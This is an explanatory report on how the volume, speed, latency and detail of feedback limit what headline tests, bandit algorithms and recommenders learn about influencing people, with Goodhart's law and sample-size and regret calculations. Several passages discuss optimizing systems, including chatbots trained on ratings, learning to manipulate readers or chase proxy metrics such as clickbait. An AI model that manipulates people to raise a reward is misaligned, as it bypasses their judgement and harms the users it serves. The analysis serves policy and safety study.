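# How the speed and volume of feedback affect what optimizing systems learn about influencing people

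## How an optimizing system learns from people's reactions

An optimizing system is a program, or an organisation using one, that changes what it shows people to raise a measured score. News sites use such systems to pick headlines, advertisers to pick ads, and video and social media platforms to fill feeds, while AI companies train chatbots partly on the ratings users give to replies. In each case, the system shows people something, records how they react, and uses the record to decide what to show next. How much it can learn about influencing people depends on how many reactions it gets, how soon they arrive, how much each one reveals and how often the system acts on them.

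### One turn of the loop

Choosing between two headlines is about the simplest case. Suppose a city finds lead in the tap water at three of its schools. An editor at the local news site writes two headlines: "Tests find lead in water at three city schools" and "You won't believe what is in your child's school water". The site's software shows each homepage visitor one of the two at random and records whether they click. After several thousand visitors, it compares the click rates and from then on shows everyone the headline with the higher rate. The editor then writes the next pair, knowing a little more about what this audience clicks on.

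The click rate in this example is a proxy for something the site's operators care about but cannot easily measure, such as whether readers got news they were glad to have.

Newsrooms run much the same loop when they test headlines. Hagar and Diakopoulos (2019) interviewed ten people in the media industry about the practice for *Optimizing Content with A/B Headline Testing*. A test usually compares two to five headlines, and occasionally as many as a dozen. Some tools automatically switch every reader to the winning headline, and others leave the choice to an editor.

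The fullest public record comes from Upworthy, an American publisher that tested its articles before promoting them. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released 32,487 of its 2013–2015 tests in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. *LOLA* (2024), a paper on using language models to help test headlines, reports that the average test had 4.64 versions, each with about 3,570 showings and 54 clicks, a click rate of 1.52%. The optimizing system at Upworthy was the software and the editors together. The editors watched the counts on a dashboard, stopped a test when they thought they had seen enough, and sometimes overruled the result. If they liked none of the versions, they wrote new ones and tested again.

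### A/B tests and bandits

An A/B test randomly assigns people to versions of something and compares their reactions. In a headline test, random assignment makes the groups of readers alike on average, so a difference in clicks too large to be luck must come from the headlines. Upworthy seems to have lost this safeguard for about half a year, when a caching fault probably interfered with random assignment in as many as 7,004 tests, 22% of the archive (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2024, *Author Correction*). The site appears to have served one version at a time. Upworthy's staff believed that its audience could change from one day to the next with whatever article was circulating, so some of those tests may have measured differences between audiences as much as between headlines. Even a sound A/B test shows many readers a weaker headline until it ends. At Yahoo's front page, where each test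 filled the first hour of an article's life, that hour accounted for 24% of all showings (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019, *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing*).

A bandit is an algorithm that chooses repeatedly among options and learns from each result while serving people. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler at a row of them has to find out which pays best while spending money on all of them. In the version that Mao and colleagues proposed for Yahoo, the program keeps a range of plausible click rates for each headline, which narrows as evidence comes in. For every reader, it draws one value at random from each range and shows the headline with the highest draw. A headline that does badly is soon rarely shown, but one with little evidence still gets a chance. In simulations on real Yahoo traffic, this collected 3.69% more clicks than the one-hour test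 and showed the weaker headlines 72% less often. *Reading dies in complexity* (Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers, 2024) describes how *The Washington Post* used a tool of the same type for its headline tests in 2021 and 2022. If there was no clear winner after 20 minutes, the tool chose whichever headline was ahead.

### Volume, frequency, latency and detail

Four properties describe the feedback in any such loop.

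- Volume is the number of human reactions the system can learn from. In the average Upworthy test it was about 3,570 for each version, counting the readers who did not click.
- Frequency is how often the system changes its behaviour in response to reactions. Yahoo's one-hour test did so once per article. A bandit may do so every few minutes.
- Latency is the time between showing something and receiving the signal about its effect. A click arrives within seconds, whereas a reader's decision to renew a subscription may take a year.
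- Detail is how much information each reaction carries, including whether the system can tie it to one person. The unit is the bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. At Upworthy's click rate "no" was nearly certain in advance, so each reader's response carried only about 0.11 bits.

Volume, update frequency, latency and detail can each change while the others stay fixed. Volume differs if two sites run the same software on the same schedule but one has a hundred times as many readers. Low volume can make testing impractical, and some of the smaller sites that Hagar and Diakopoulos studied gave it up because they could not get meaningful results. To compare update frequencies, Mao and colleagues ran their bandit on the same traffic at different intervals and found that hourly updates produced about 1.5% fewer clicks than updates every minute. To change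 latency alone, a site could hold back each click for a day before passing it to the program. The number of reactions and the update schedule would stay the same, but every decision would be based on clicks at least a day old. Detail changes if the site also records how long each reader stayed on the article or which account made the click.

In practice, feedback that arrives quickly also tends to arrive in large volume. Nieman Lab reported that the Huffington Post picked the winner between two headlines after five minutes, which was long enough only because so many people visited the site. If its headlines were better tuned than a small local paper's, most of the advantage would come from that traffic, though someone comparing the two might credit the speed.

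Optimization pressure is how strongly the search for a higher score shapes what people see. An editor who picks the better of two headlines she would have been happy to run applies little pressure. A program that writes 500 headlines and keeps one applies a lot, but only if it can tell which one is best. If 10,000 readers are split evenly among 500 headlines, each headline gets 20 readers and, at Upworthy's click rate, less than one click on average. The pressure a system can apply therefore depends on its feedback as well as on how many options it can generate.

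### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence, the broadest of these words, covers any effect on what people believe, want or do. Both headlines about the school water influence readers, since both get some people to open an article they would otherwise have skipped. Persuasion, in the sense philosophers call rational persuasion, works by offering reasons that a person can weigh, and the plain headline comes close to that.

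Manipulation influences people by bypassing their judgement. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define it as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, also think that covertness is probably necessary. On their account, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if the person assents to it and coercion if not. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that people commonly count nagging and guilt trips as manipulation, even though both are hard to miss. At Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, use "persuasion" more broadly, for any influence directed at changing a belief or behaviour,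 and treat manipulation as its harmful subset. The teasing headline is a disputed case, because a reader can see that it is a tease and click anyway.

A click on a teasing headline adds exactly as much to the click rate as a click on a plain one, so a program that searches only for a higher click rate does not distinguish between these ways of getting clicks. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so raises the reward it receives in training, whether or not any designer wanted that. They add that a system may fail to act on an incentive because it has too little data, training or capacity. The properties of feedback therefore affect whether a system learns to manipulate people. A system on a site with little feedback may have the same incentive as one on a site with rich feedback but never learn how to act on it.

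Rewarding a system for people's reactions does not in itself favour manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, in which a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how likely people were to change their beliefs or behaviour. The model was following instructions rather than learning from the participants, so the result is only indirect evidence about optimizing systems. Still, it suggests that a system optimizing for stronger reactions would learn to use manipulation or honest argument depending on which works better.

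### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. Goodhart's law is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out when this happens and how bad it gets.

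El-Mhamdi and Hoang model a proxy as the true goal plus a discrepancy, M = G + ξ. For a headline, G might be how well it serves readers, M its click rate on a suitable scale, and ξ everything else that earns clicks, such as a tease, a scare or luck. Picking the headline with the highest M means selecting partly for high G and partly for high ξ. The effect of harder selection depends on how often extreme values of ξ occur. If ξ follows a bell curve, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers fades, but extremely slowly. If very large discrepancies are more common than very large real gains, the top of the ranking fills with headlines that have high ξ, and selecting even harder leaves readers worse off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it weak Goodhart when further optimization is useless and strong Goodhart when it does harm.

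Their rule of thumb is that when the discrepancy between proxy and goal has a thick tail, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can be counterproductive, even if the two have a correlation of 0.99. Picking the best of a dozen headlines is already narrower than that, at about the top 8%. The calculation assumes that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, and it does not establish how thick the tail is for headlines.

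More feedback reduces the part of the discrepancy caused by luck, which averages out as readers accumulate, but not the part caused by teasing. A site with a hundred times the traffic will identify its highest-scoring headline far more reliably. If that headline scores well because it teases readers, the extra traffic has made the site better at finding headlines that tease.

The gap between how people react and what they want can be large. Kohavi (2012) describes a bug that caused Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to return very poor results to the users in one experiment. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. By those measures the bug looked like a big improvement, presumably because people who do not find an answer search again. Facebook had a similar problem with headlines. El-Arini and Tang (2014) wrote in *News Feed FYI* that click-bait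 posts drew many clicks and therefore rose in people's feeds, even though 80% of the time people in a survey preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article before clicking.

### The same feedback can serve people better

Facebook's remedy was to use more feedback. It began to consider how long people spent reading away from Facebook after a click, and how many of those who clicked went on to like, comment on or share the post. These signals carry more detail than a click and take longer to arrive. A rule that allowed Facebook to record only clicks would have prevented this remedy. But the richer signals are still proxies. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) gives two reasons why the most engaging content may not be the most useful. It may keep people hooked, or it may take longer to give them what they came for, like a long series of instructional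 videos when one short video would have been enough.

Feedback can also teach writers things they would not have guessed. Shulman and colleagues found that readers clicked slightly more on simply worded headlines, both in 7,371 tests at *The Washington Post* and in 22,664 at Upworthy. Professional journalists given a headline-reading task did not favour the simpler versions, so a newsroom that relied on its own taste might well have missed the pattern. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, found that negative wording also attracted clicks in Upworthy's tests, so a site that follows its click rate can learn from the same data to write both more clearly and more gloomily.

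Some systems must influence people to be useful, such as Carroll and colleagues' example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises so that students learn more. Capping or delaying feedback would reduce a system's ability to help people as well as its ability to manipulate them, and the balance probably differs between kinds of limit. Which of volume, frequency, latency and detail adds most to a system's influence over people, and which could a company or a regulator usefully limit?

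## How the number of reactions limits what a system can learn

Two groups of readers who see the same headline will almost never click at the same rate. Some people are busy, some have already read the story, and some tap the screen by accident. So if one headline does slightly better than another, an editor cannot tell at once whether the headline or the readers made the difference. More readers help, but only slowly, because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so a site needs four times as many readers to halve the error.

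### How many people a test needs

A common rule of thumb turns this into a sample size. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, give it in this form:

n ≈ 16σ²/Δ²

Here n is the number of people who must see each version, Δ is the smallest difference the tester wants to detect, and σ² is the variance of the outcome, a measure of how much it differs from person to person. The rule assumes the conventional 5% significance level, meaning the test finds a difference no more than 5% of the time when the versions are equal, and the conventional 80% power, meaning it detects a true difference of Δ 80% of the time. To meet both standards, Δ must be about 2.8 times the standard error of the measured difference, which is √(2σ²/n). Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × σ²/Δ², or about 16σ²/Δ².

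For clicks, σ² equals p(1 − p), where p is the click rate. If 5% of visitors click, σ² is 0.0475. A 10% relative lift would bring the rate to 5.5%, and detecting it takes about 30,400 people per version. A 1% lift would bring the rate to 5.05%, and detecting it takes about 3 million people per version, because a difference one tenth the size requires a hundred times the sample. A site that splits 50,000 visitors a day between two versions would need about 1.2 days to detect the 10% lift and about 122 days to detect the 1% lift.

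By the same rule, the average Upworthy test could reliably detect only a lift of about 54% or more. Shulman and colleagues could still detect the slight advantage of simple wording because they analysed thousands of tests together. A system that learns general lessons about wording can likewise pool reactions from many tests, so capping the size of each test would do little to stop it unless the cap also restricted pooling.

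### Picking the best of many versions

The sample-size rule suits someone who wants to be fairly sure that a difference is real, but an optimizing system often doesn't need to be. If two headlines cost the same to run, a site loses nothing on average by choosing whichever is ahead, even when the lead may be luck. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared several statistical corrections for luck in simulated experiments in *Valuing Winners*. If the only goal is to pick the best version, they recommend choosing the one with the highest uncorrected average.

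How much does a system gain by picking the leader among k versions? Suppose that the true click rates follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and that measuring each one adds random error with standard deviation e. The measured rates then spread more widely than the true ones, with standard deviation √(s² + e²). On average the leader sits c(k) of these standard deviations above the mean, where c(k) is the expected highest value among k draws from a standard bell curve. Only a share s²/(s² + e²) of its lead is real, and the rest is luck. Multiplying the lead by the real share gives the expected gain:

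gain = c(k) × s²/√(s² + e²)

Testing more versions raises c(k), but it divides the audience into smaller groups, which raises e. The table gives the gain in percentage points when the average click rate is 5%, s is 0.2 points and the site splits its audience equally among the versions.

| Versions | c(k) | Gain with 1,000,000 people | Gain with 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
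| 100 | 2.51 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Testing 100 versions on a million people works better than testing 10, but testing 1,000 works worse than either. Each of the 1,000 versions gets only 1,000 viewers, so the one with the highest click rate leads mostly by luck. Its click rate would be about 7.3% in the test and about 5.2% afterwards.

With 100,000 people, testing 10 versions is the best of the three options, with a gain of 0.21 points. In this example, a tenfold cut in volume therefore removes only about 40% of the gain, provided the system also tests fewer versions. If it kept testing 100, it would lose nearly 60%. The cut looks more damaging under the sample-size rule alone, because the smallest lift a test can reliably detect becomes about three times as large.

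Cutting the audience removes a larger share of the gain when the versions are more alike. A standard deviation of 0.2 points is 4% of the average click rate, which is a lot for a product that a company has already tuned for years. If s were 0.02 points, ten versions would gain about 0.009 points with a million people and 0.003 with 100,000, a loss of about two thirds. The largest possible loss from a tenfold cut in this model, for a fixed number of versions, is about 68%. A cut also removes a larger share when the audience is already small. In the original example, a second tenfold cut, to 10,000 people, would reduce the gain from ten versions from 0.21 to 0.09 points, a loss of nearly 60%. A cap on volume would therefore most restrain systems that are searching for small improvements or already have few reactions. A bandit would gain somewhat more from the same audience than this equal split,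 because it moves people away from weak versions early.

### Testing at industrial scale

The largest platforms have plenty of reactions to learn from. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. Booking.com runs more than 25,000, Microsoft about 100,000 and Meta "hundreds of thousands". A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months.

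Bing reported in 2013 that it had over 250 experiments running on a typical day and that almost every user was in about 15 of them. Even a huge audience could not supply that many tests if each person took part in only one. If the software assigns people to each test independently, the effects of the other tests mostly average out, and one click can serve as evidence in all 15. A feedback limit based on the number of people would not account for this reuse.

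Most tested ideas fail. *Real-world experiments* quotes an older finding from Microsoft that about a third of tested ideas improved their target metric, a third made no significant difference and a third made it worse. Success seems to be rarer in heavily optimized products. In its summary of a talk by Kohavi, the analytics company Amplitude gives success rates of 15% for Bing and about 10% for Google Ads, Netflix and Booking.com.

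The successes are also small. Kohavi and his co-authors, who together have reviewed thousands of experiments at large companies, put the typical lift at under 1%. At Airbnb, 250 experiments on search ranking over a year and a half raised the share of visitors who booked by 6% in total. The average successful experiment contributed 0.3%, which implies about 20 successes. A site with a fiftieth of the traffic probably could not have detected gains that small.

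When real improvements are this rare, a good share of the apparent ones are due to chance. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work and 900 do nothing. At 80% power, it will find 80 of the 100. At the 5% significance level, about 2.5% of the 900 will look like improvements by chance and another 2.5% will look harmful. About 23 of the 103 apparent improvements, or 22%, will therefore be false. Kohavi and colleagues give the same figure for companies with a success rate of 10%, the median across the organisations they cite.

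Versions that really are better also usually look better than they are, because the versions that come out on top tend to be both good and lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it can be extreme in small tests. Biswas, Abell and Chacko (2023) reported in the *Journal of Consumer Research* that rounding the corners of a website's buttons increased clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. A test that small reaches significance only if the measured increase is around 50% or more. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three large websites with over 7 million users in all. Together, the tests gave an estimated increase of 0.21%, and they could not rule out zero. Even the test on the SeaWorld Orlando site, which included 2.9 million users over six weeks, had only a 39% chance of detecting an increase of 0.21%.

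A system that gets few reactions will learn false lessons along with true ones, and its operators will tend to overestimate what it has achieved. It is less likely to find wording that manipulates people effectively, but it may adopt an aggressive tactic because of a chance result and keep using it.

### When many small tests beat a few large ones

The table above assumes a bell curve, in which no version is vastly better than the rest, but real products sometimes have one that is. *Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes a Microsoft employee's idea in 2012 for changing how Bing displayed ad headlines. It needed only a few days of an engineer's time, but managers gave it a low priority and it sat unused for months. When an engineer tested it, revenue rose by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. Detecting a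 12% lift takes 1/144 as many people as detecting a 1% lift.

In *A/B Testing* (2018), a draft of the paper later published as *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues work out how such outliers affect the best size for a test. Their model company has many ideas and a fixed pool of users, whom it can spread over tests of many ideas or concentrate on a few. Each test gives a noisy estimate of an idea's effect, and the company adopts every idea that it then expects to help. The average idea is slightly harmful, so without evidence the company adopts nothing.

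Which is better depends on how common very large effects are. Suppose that the chance of an effect larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−α) when x is large. A low α means a fat tail, with more giant successes and failures. The dividing line is α = 3, and Azevedo and his co-authors give a rough argument for this.

If the company adopts only ideas whose measured effect is at least 5 standard errors above the mean, it will adopt nearly every idea whose true effect exceeds 7 standard errors. The standard error is σ/√n, so a larger test (higher n) lowers this threshold. The total value of all the ideas above the threshold is proportional to n^((α−1)/2).

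If α is 2, the value of a test grows in proportion to √n. Quadrupling the users only doubles the value, so the company does better to run four small tests than one large one. If α is 5, the value of a small test grows in proportion to n². Quadrupling the users then multiplies the value by sixteen, so the company should concentrate on a few ideas. If α is 3, the value grows in proportion to n, and neither approach has an advantage.

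The paper then estimates α from 1,466 tests at Bing, which averaged about 19 million users each. The main metric was the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for. Most changes hardly moved it. The standard deviation of the measured effects was 0.063%, but the largest was 1.5%. The estimate of α for this metric was 1.15, which indicates an extremely fat tail. On the fitted model, a test with 1 million users would deliver 75% of the value of a test with 20 million. Testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would raise the overall gain by about 18%. The published version, which the newsletter article *The inequality of A/B testing* discusses, attributes 74.8% of Bing's historical gains to the top 2% of ideas.

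Azevedo and colleagues warn against extending the result to smaller or newer products, though in a later overview, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), they cite evidence of fat tails at Facebook and eBay as well. Small tests may also be worthwhile without fat tails. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) concludes that if testing costs nothing, companies should test many more ideas on fewer people each and accept weaker evidence than the usual 5% threshold. How much weaker can be surprising. In the 2019 overview, a company with Bing's distribution of effects and no cost of adopting an idea should adopt anything with a p-value below 32%. (The p-value is the chance of a result at least this good if the idea does nothing.)

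If a few outliers supply most of the gain, limiting volume weakens a system less than the sample-size rule suggests. The system mainly misses subtle influences and can still find strong ones easily. It is not obvious that this is safer than missing the strong ones. A headline may double the click rate because it is clear or because it is outrageous, and a small test would detect the effect in either case.

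Low volume may also affect which proxy a company uses. Bing's engineers tracked two measures of long-run engagement, which they considered more important than the short-run metrics. The estimates of α for these measures were about 4, so by the same theory they need large tests. But even with 20 million users, the engineers seldom detected a change in them, so they based most decisions on short-run metrics such as search success. A company with a tenth of the volume would be even less likely to detect whether a change helped its users in the long run, but it could still measure clicks fairly well. A cap on volume could therefore push it further towards short-run metrics, which are easier to measure.

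### Influences too small for anyone to notice

Very large samples can reveal effects that no individual would notice. The best-known example is a Facebook experiment reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts from the News Feeds of the 689,003 people in the study. Some people saw fewer of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and others saw fewer that contained negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden on a given viewing, depending on the person. Control groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in people's own posts.

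When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. The average participant wrote fewer than 200 words that week, so the largest of these effects was about one fewer positive word for every five or six people.

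The largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations. For effects measured in standard deviations, the sample-size rule becomes 16/d², where d is the effect, so detecting an effect of 0.02 takes 40,000 people per group. The study had about 155,000 in each. A psychology laboratory with 100 people per group could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4, twenty times as large. The rise in positive words was only 0.008 standard deviations. Detecting it reliably would take about 250,000 people per group, more than the study had, so that finding is less secure.

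The word counts may not reflect moods, since people might simply match the tone of what they read. Kramer and his co-authors reply that imitation alone cannot explain why removing negative posts led people to write more positive words, but that argument depends on the weakest of the four results. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (2014), Coviello, Sohn and colleagues found a similar spread of emotional expression without altering anyone's feed. In data from millions of Facebook users, rain affected the emotional tone of people's posts and of their friends' posts in cities where it was not raining.

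An optimizing system could learn from such an experiment without measuring mood. People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words overall, while those who saw fewer negative posts wrote only 0.3% fewer. A program that scored feeds by how much people write would learn to keep the positive posts, even if nobody at the company had thought about emotions. The emotional effect on any one person is tiny. A system that found hundreds of influences of this size and applied them together might have a noticeable effect, as Airbnb's small improvements did on bookings, but the experiment did not test whether emotional influences add up this way.

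The paper caused an outcry. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, a textbook account, critics objected mainly that participants had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms of service and that the study had no meaningful outside ethical review. The paper argued that agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy constituted informed consent. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that the study did not fall under its programme for protecting human subjects because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes.

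In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US government's rules on human research. Verma was still concerned that the company might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out. The researchers described the experiment as one of the tests Facebook continually runs to develop its ranking algorithm, and journals review only the tests that companies choose to publish.

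## How much frequent updating adds

Two news sites with the same million readers could learn from them at very different speeds. One adjusts its headlines after every click, while the other looks at its results once a month. Both collect the same number of reactions, but the second may keep showing a weak headline for weeks after it has enough evidence to drop it. The harm from this delay depends mainly on whether the site's readers and headlines stay the same in the meantime.

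### Measuring what a slow system loses

Regret is the score a bandit loses compared with always choosing the best option. Over T decisions,

regret = T × μ* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T)

where μ* is the average reward of the best option and μ_t is the average reward of the option the system picks at decision t. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, counted a click as a reward of 1 and no click as 0. With that choice, μ is a click rate and regret is the expected number of lost clicks.

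Suppose a site shows one of two headlines to each of a million readers, and their click rates are 5.5% and 5%. The site loses an average of 0.005 clicks for each reader who sees the weaker headline. If it splits the first 100,000 readers evenly and then shows the leader to the other 900,000, it loses about 250 clicks during the test. There is also a chance of about 1 in 5,000 that the weaker headline is ahead after the test, which adds about one click to the expected loss. Updating more than once could therefore gain the site at most about 250 more clicks out of a possible 55,000, or less than 0.5%.

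The site did well partly because its test was a suitable length. If the headlines had performed more similarly, 100,000 readers might not have been enough to find the better one, while a larger difference would have made most of the test a waste. Since nobody knows the difference in advance, theorists usually look at a method's worst-case regret, which is its regret at whatever difference makes that regret largest.

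### A bandit with only a few updates

Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, studied this question for two treatments. They had clinical trials in mind, where doctors treat patients in groups and use the results from one group to plan the next. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the analysis to any number of options, K, with a method called batched successive elimination. The system divides its T decisions into M batches and can change its behaviour only between batches, so it updates M − 1 times.

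1. In the first batch, it shows every option equally often.
2. At the end of the batch, it works out each option's average reward so far. It drops every option that trails the leader by more than luck could plausibly explain. The margin is √(γ log(TK)/n), where n is the number of times it has shown each surviving option and γ is a constant of at least 12.
3. It shows the survivors equally often in the next batch, drops the weak ones again, and repeats this until one batch remains.
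4. In the last batch, it shows only the option with the highest average. Further testing would be pointless, since the system could never use the results. Perchet and colleagues call this step "go for broke".

The lengths of the batches matter a great deal. After t decisions, the random error in the averages is roughly 1/√t, so any option that survives probably trails the best one by no more than about that much. A batch that ends at decision t_m therefore loses at most about t_m/√t_(m−1), where t_(m−1) is the end of the batch before. Gao and colleagues choose the lengths so that this loss is the same in every batch. If the last batch must end at T, the worst-case regret is then about

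T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

The table gives the results for a million decisions.

| Batches (M) | Updates | Decisions made by the end of each batch | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10,000; 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 2,700; 139,000; 1,000,000 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 3 | 1,600; 63,000; 398,000; 1,000,000 | 1,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,999 | every decision | 1,000 |

These figures leave out constants, logarithms and the number of options, so they are better for comparing the rows than for predicting a real site's losses. A second update cuts the worst-case regret by almost three quarters, and a third cuts the remainder by 40%. The other 999,996 updates together cut what is left by less than 40%. They cannot bring it below about √T, or 1,000, because a system with only T decisions cannot reliably detect a difference between options smaller than about 1/√T. Over T decisions, a difference of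 that size adds up to a loss of about √T.

Perchet and colleagues show for two options, and Gao and colleagues for any number of options, that about log log T batches are enough to come close to this limit. In base 2, log log T is 4.3 for a million decisions and 5.3 for a trillion, so a system that squares its number of decisions needs only about one more batch.

The worst case involves options that are almost equally good. When one option is clearly better, a constantly updating system soon drops the others, and its regret grows only with log T. A batched system needs about log T batches to match this instance-dependent rate, or about 14 for a million decisions. It falls behind when the evidence against an option becomes conclusive just after an update, because it must keep showing that option until the next update. If the total number of decisions grows by a factor of b with each batch,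 this delay can multiply the regret by about b. For a million decisions, b is 10 with six batches and 2.7 with 14.

Ren, Jin and Xu (2024) prove in *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* that about log log T batches also suffice when the reward depends on known features of each option. According to *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* (2026), several recent methods need only about log log T updates even when the system tailors its choice to each person, as long as people keep arriving from the same population.

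A company under a feedback limit would probably have to update its system on someone else's schedule. Qiao and Wu study update times that the system cannot choose in *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026). When rewards are stable, the system loses little as long as no batch is much longer than all the earlier ones combined. A weekly cap meets this condition from the second week on. A new system has to make its first week of choices without feedback, so it can lose at most a week's worth of reward in that time.

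So if people and content stay the same, a cap on update frequency barely limits what an optimizing system learns. Within a year, a system that updates once a month would learn almost any lasting human weakness that a constantly updating system could learn from the same reactions. The cap would restrict the system more if the operator also had to delete data because, as *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026) points out, results of this kind usually allow the system to keep unlimited information between updates. They also assume that every reaction arrives by the end of its batch, but purchases and subscriptions often come later.

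### When tastes and content change

This assumption of stability rarely holds for news. At Yahoo, editors refreshed the pool of front-page articles every hour, so a bandit updated once a day would mostly have been choosing among articles it had never tested. It could still have applied general lessons, such as which kinds of reader like sport, but it would have learned little about the current articles.

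Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, work out how much harder learning becomes when rewards drift. They add up the largest change in any option's average reward from each decision to the next, and call the limit on this total the variation budget, V. They then compare the system with an ideal one that always picks whichever option is best at that moment. The worst-case regret is of order

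(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

and no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

An example shows where the exponents come from. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that every 10,000 decisions a new option, chosen at random, becomes the best by 0.01. A million decisions contain 100 such periods, so V is about 1. The random error after 10,000 decisions is also about 0.01, so the system is only beginning to identify the best option when another replaces it. It therefore loses on the order of 0.01 per decision, or 10,000 in total, compared with 1,000 when rewards were stable.

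This loss occurs even if the system updates after every decision. Besbes and colleagues describe a conflict between remembering and forgetting. Old reactions reduce the random error in an estimate, but they may describe tastes that people no longer have. A drifting audience therefore reduces the effective volume of feedback and makes speed more important. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows that even when rewards have little noise, the system has to use some decisions to check options that may have improved since it last showed them.

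A cap on updates can greatly increase regret in the adversarial version of the problem, where rewards may change in whatever way hurts the system most. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2020) shows that the worst-case regret over T decisions, split into B batches of equal, predetermined length, is then about T/√B. Regret here is measured against the single option that would have done best over the whole period. For a million decisions, four batches give a regret of about 500,000, compared with 1,600 when rewards are stable. A hundred batches give about 100,000, and 10,000 batches about 10,000. Qiao and Wu find the same dependence for schedules imposed from outside, and their formula gives a higher regret for one very long batch than for several shorter ones.

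Real audiences do not change their tastes to defeat a recommender, so the loss from a cap should in practice fall between these extremes. The loss depends on how long a tactic works compared with the time between updates. Suppose a tactic starts working at a random moment, the system is already trying it on a few people, and the next update spreads it to everyone. If the tactic stops working before that update, the system never uses it on everyone. The table shows the average share of a tactic's working life that remains after the first update.

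| The tactic works for | Hourly updates | Daily updates | Weekly updates | Monthly updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 92% | 13% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 3 days | 99% | 83% | 21% | 5% |
| 60 days | 100% | 99% | 94% | 75% |

A weekly cap on updates would almost eliminate tactics that depend on a rumour or a few hours of panic after an attack. It would have little effect on tactics that work for months or years, such as the teasing and negative headlines that drew clicks at Upworthy. It would also stop a system from learning, during a flood, which wording of a warning gets people to read it.

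Frequent updating can also lead to errors when a system treats a changing audience as stable. *AExGym* (2024) tested bandits in 241 settings based on experiments at the online retailer ASOS, with updates every 12 hours or every day. When rewards changed over time, simple bandits did much worse than splitting shoppers equally between the options, presumably because they treated a temporary change in shoppers as a difference between options. A version that accounted for time could do substantially better than the equal split.

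### What recommender companies have measured

The best-known industrial evidence comes from ByteDance, the developer of TikTok. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes a recommender that trains continuously on users' reactions and copies the updates to the live service within minutes. The paper's main measure is AUC (area under the curve). For ads, this is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen ad showing that led to a click higher than a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

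In a simulation, Liu and colleagues trained a model on five days of ad-click data from the advertising company Criteo, then went through the next two days in order, one slice at a time. The model predicted the clicks in each slice before training on it, and smaller slices meant more frequent updates. The average AUC was 79.66 with updates about every five hours, 79.78 with hourly updates and 79.80 with updates every 30 minutes. A model that stopped training after the first five days scored about 79.4. Updating about every five hours produced most of the gain, and halving the interval from an hour to 30 minutes added only 0.02 points.

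Liu and colleagues also compared online training with batch training in a seven-day live test of one of ByteDance's ad models. Online training improved the AUC by between 14% and 18%, at least 30 times the largest gain in the simulation, which was about 0.5% (from 79.43 to 79.80).

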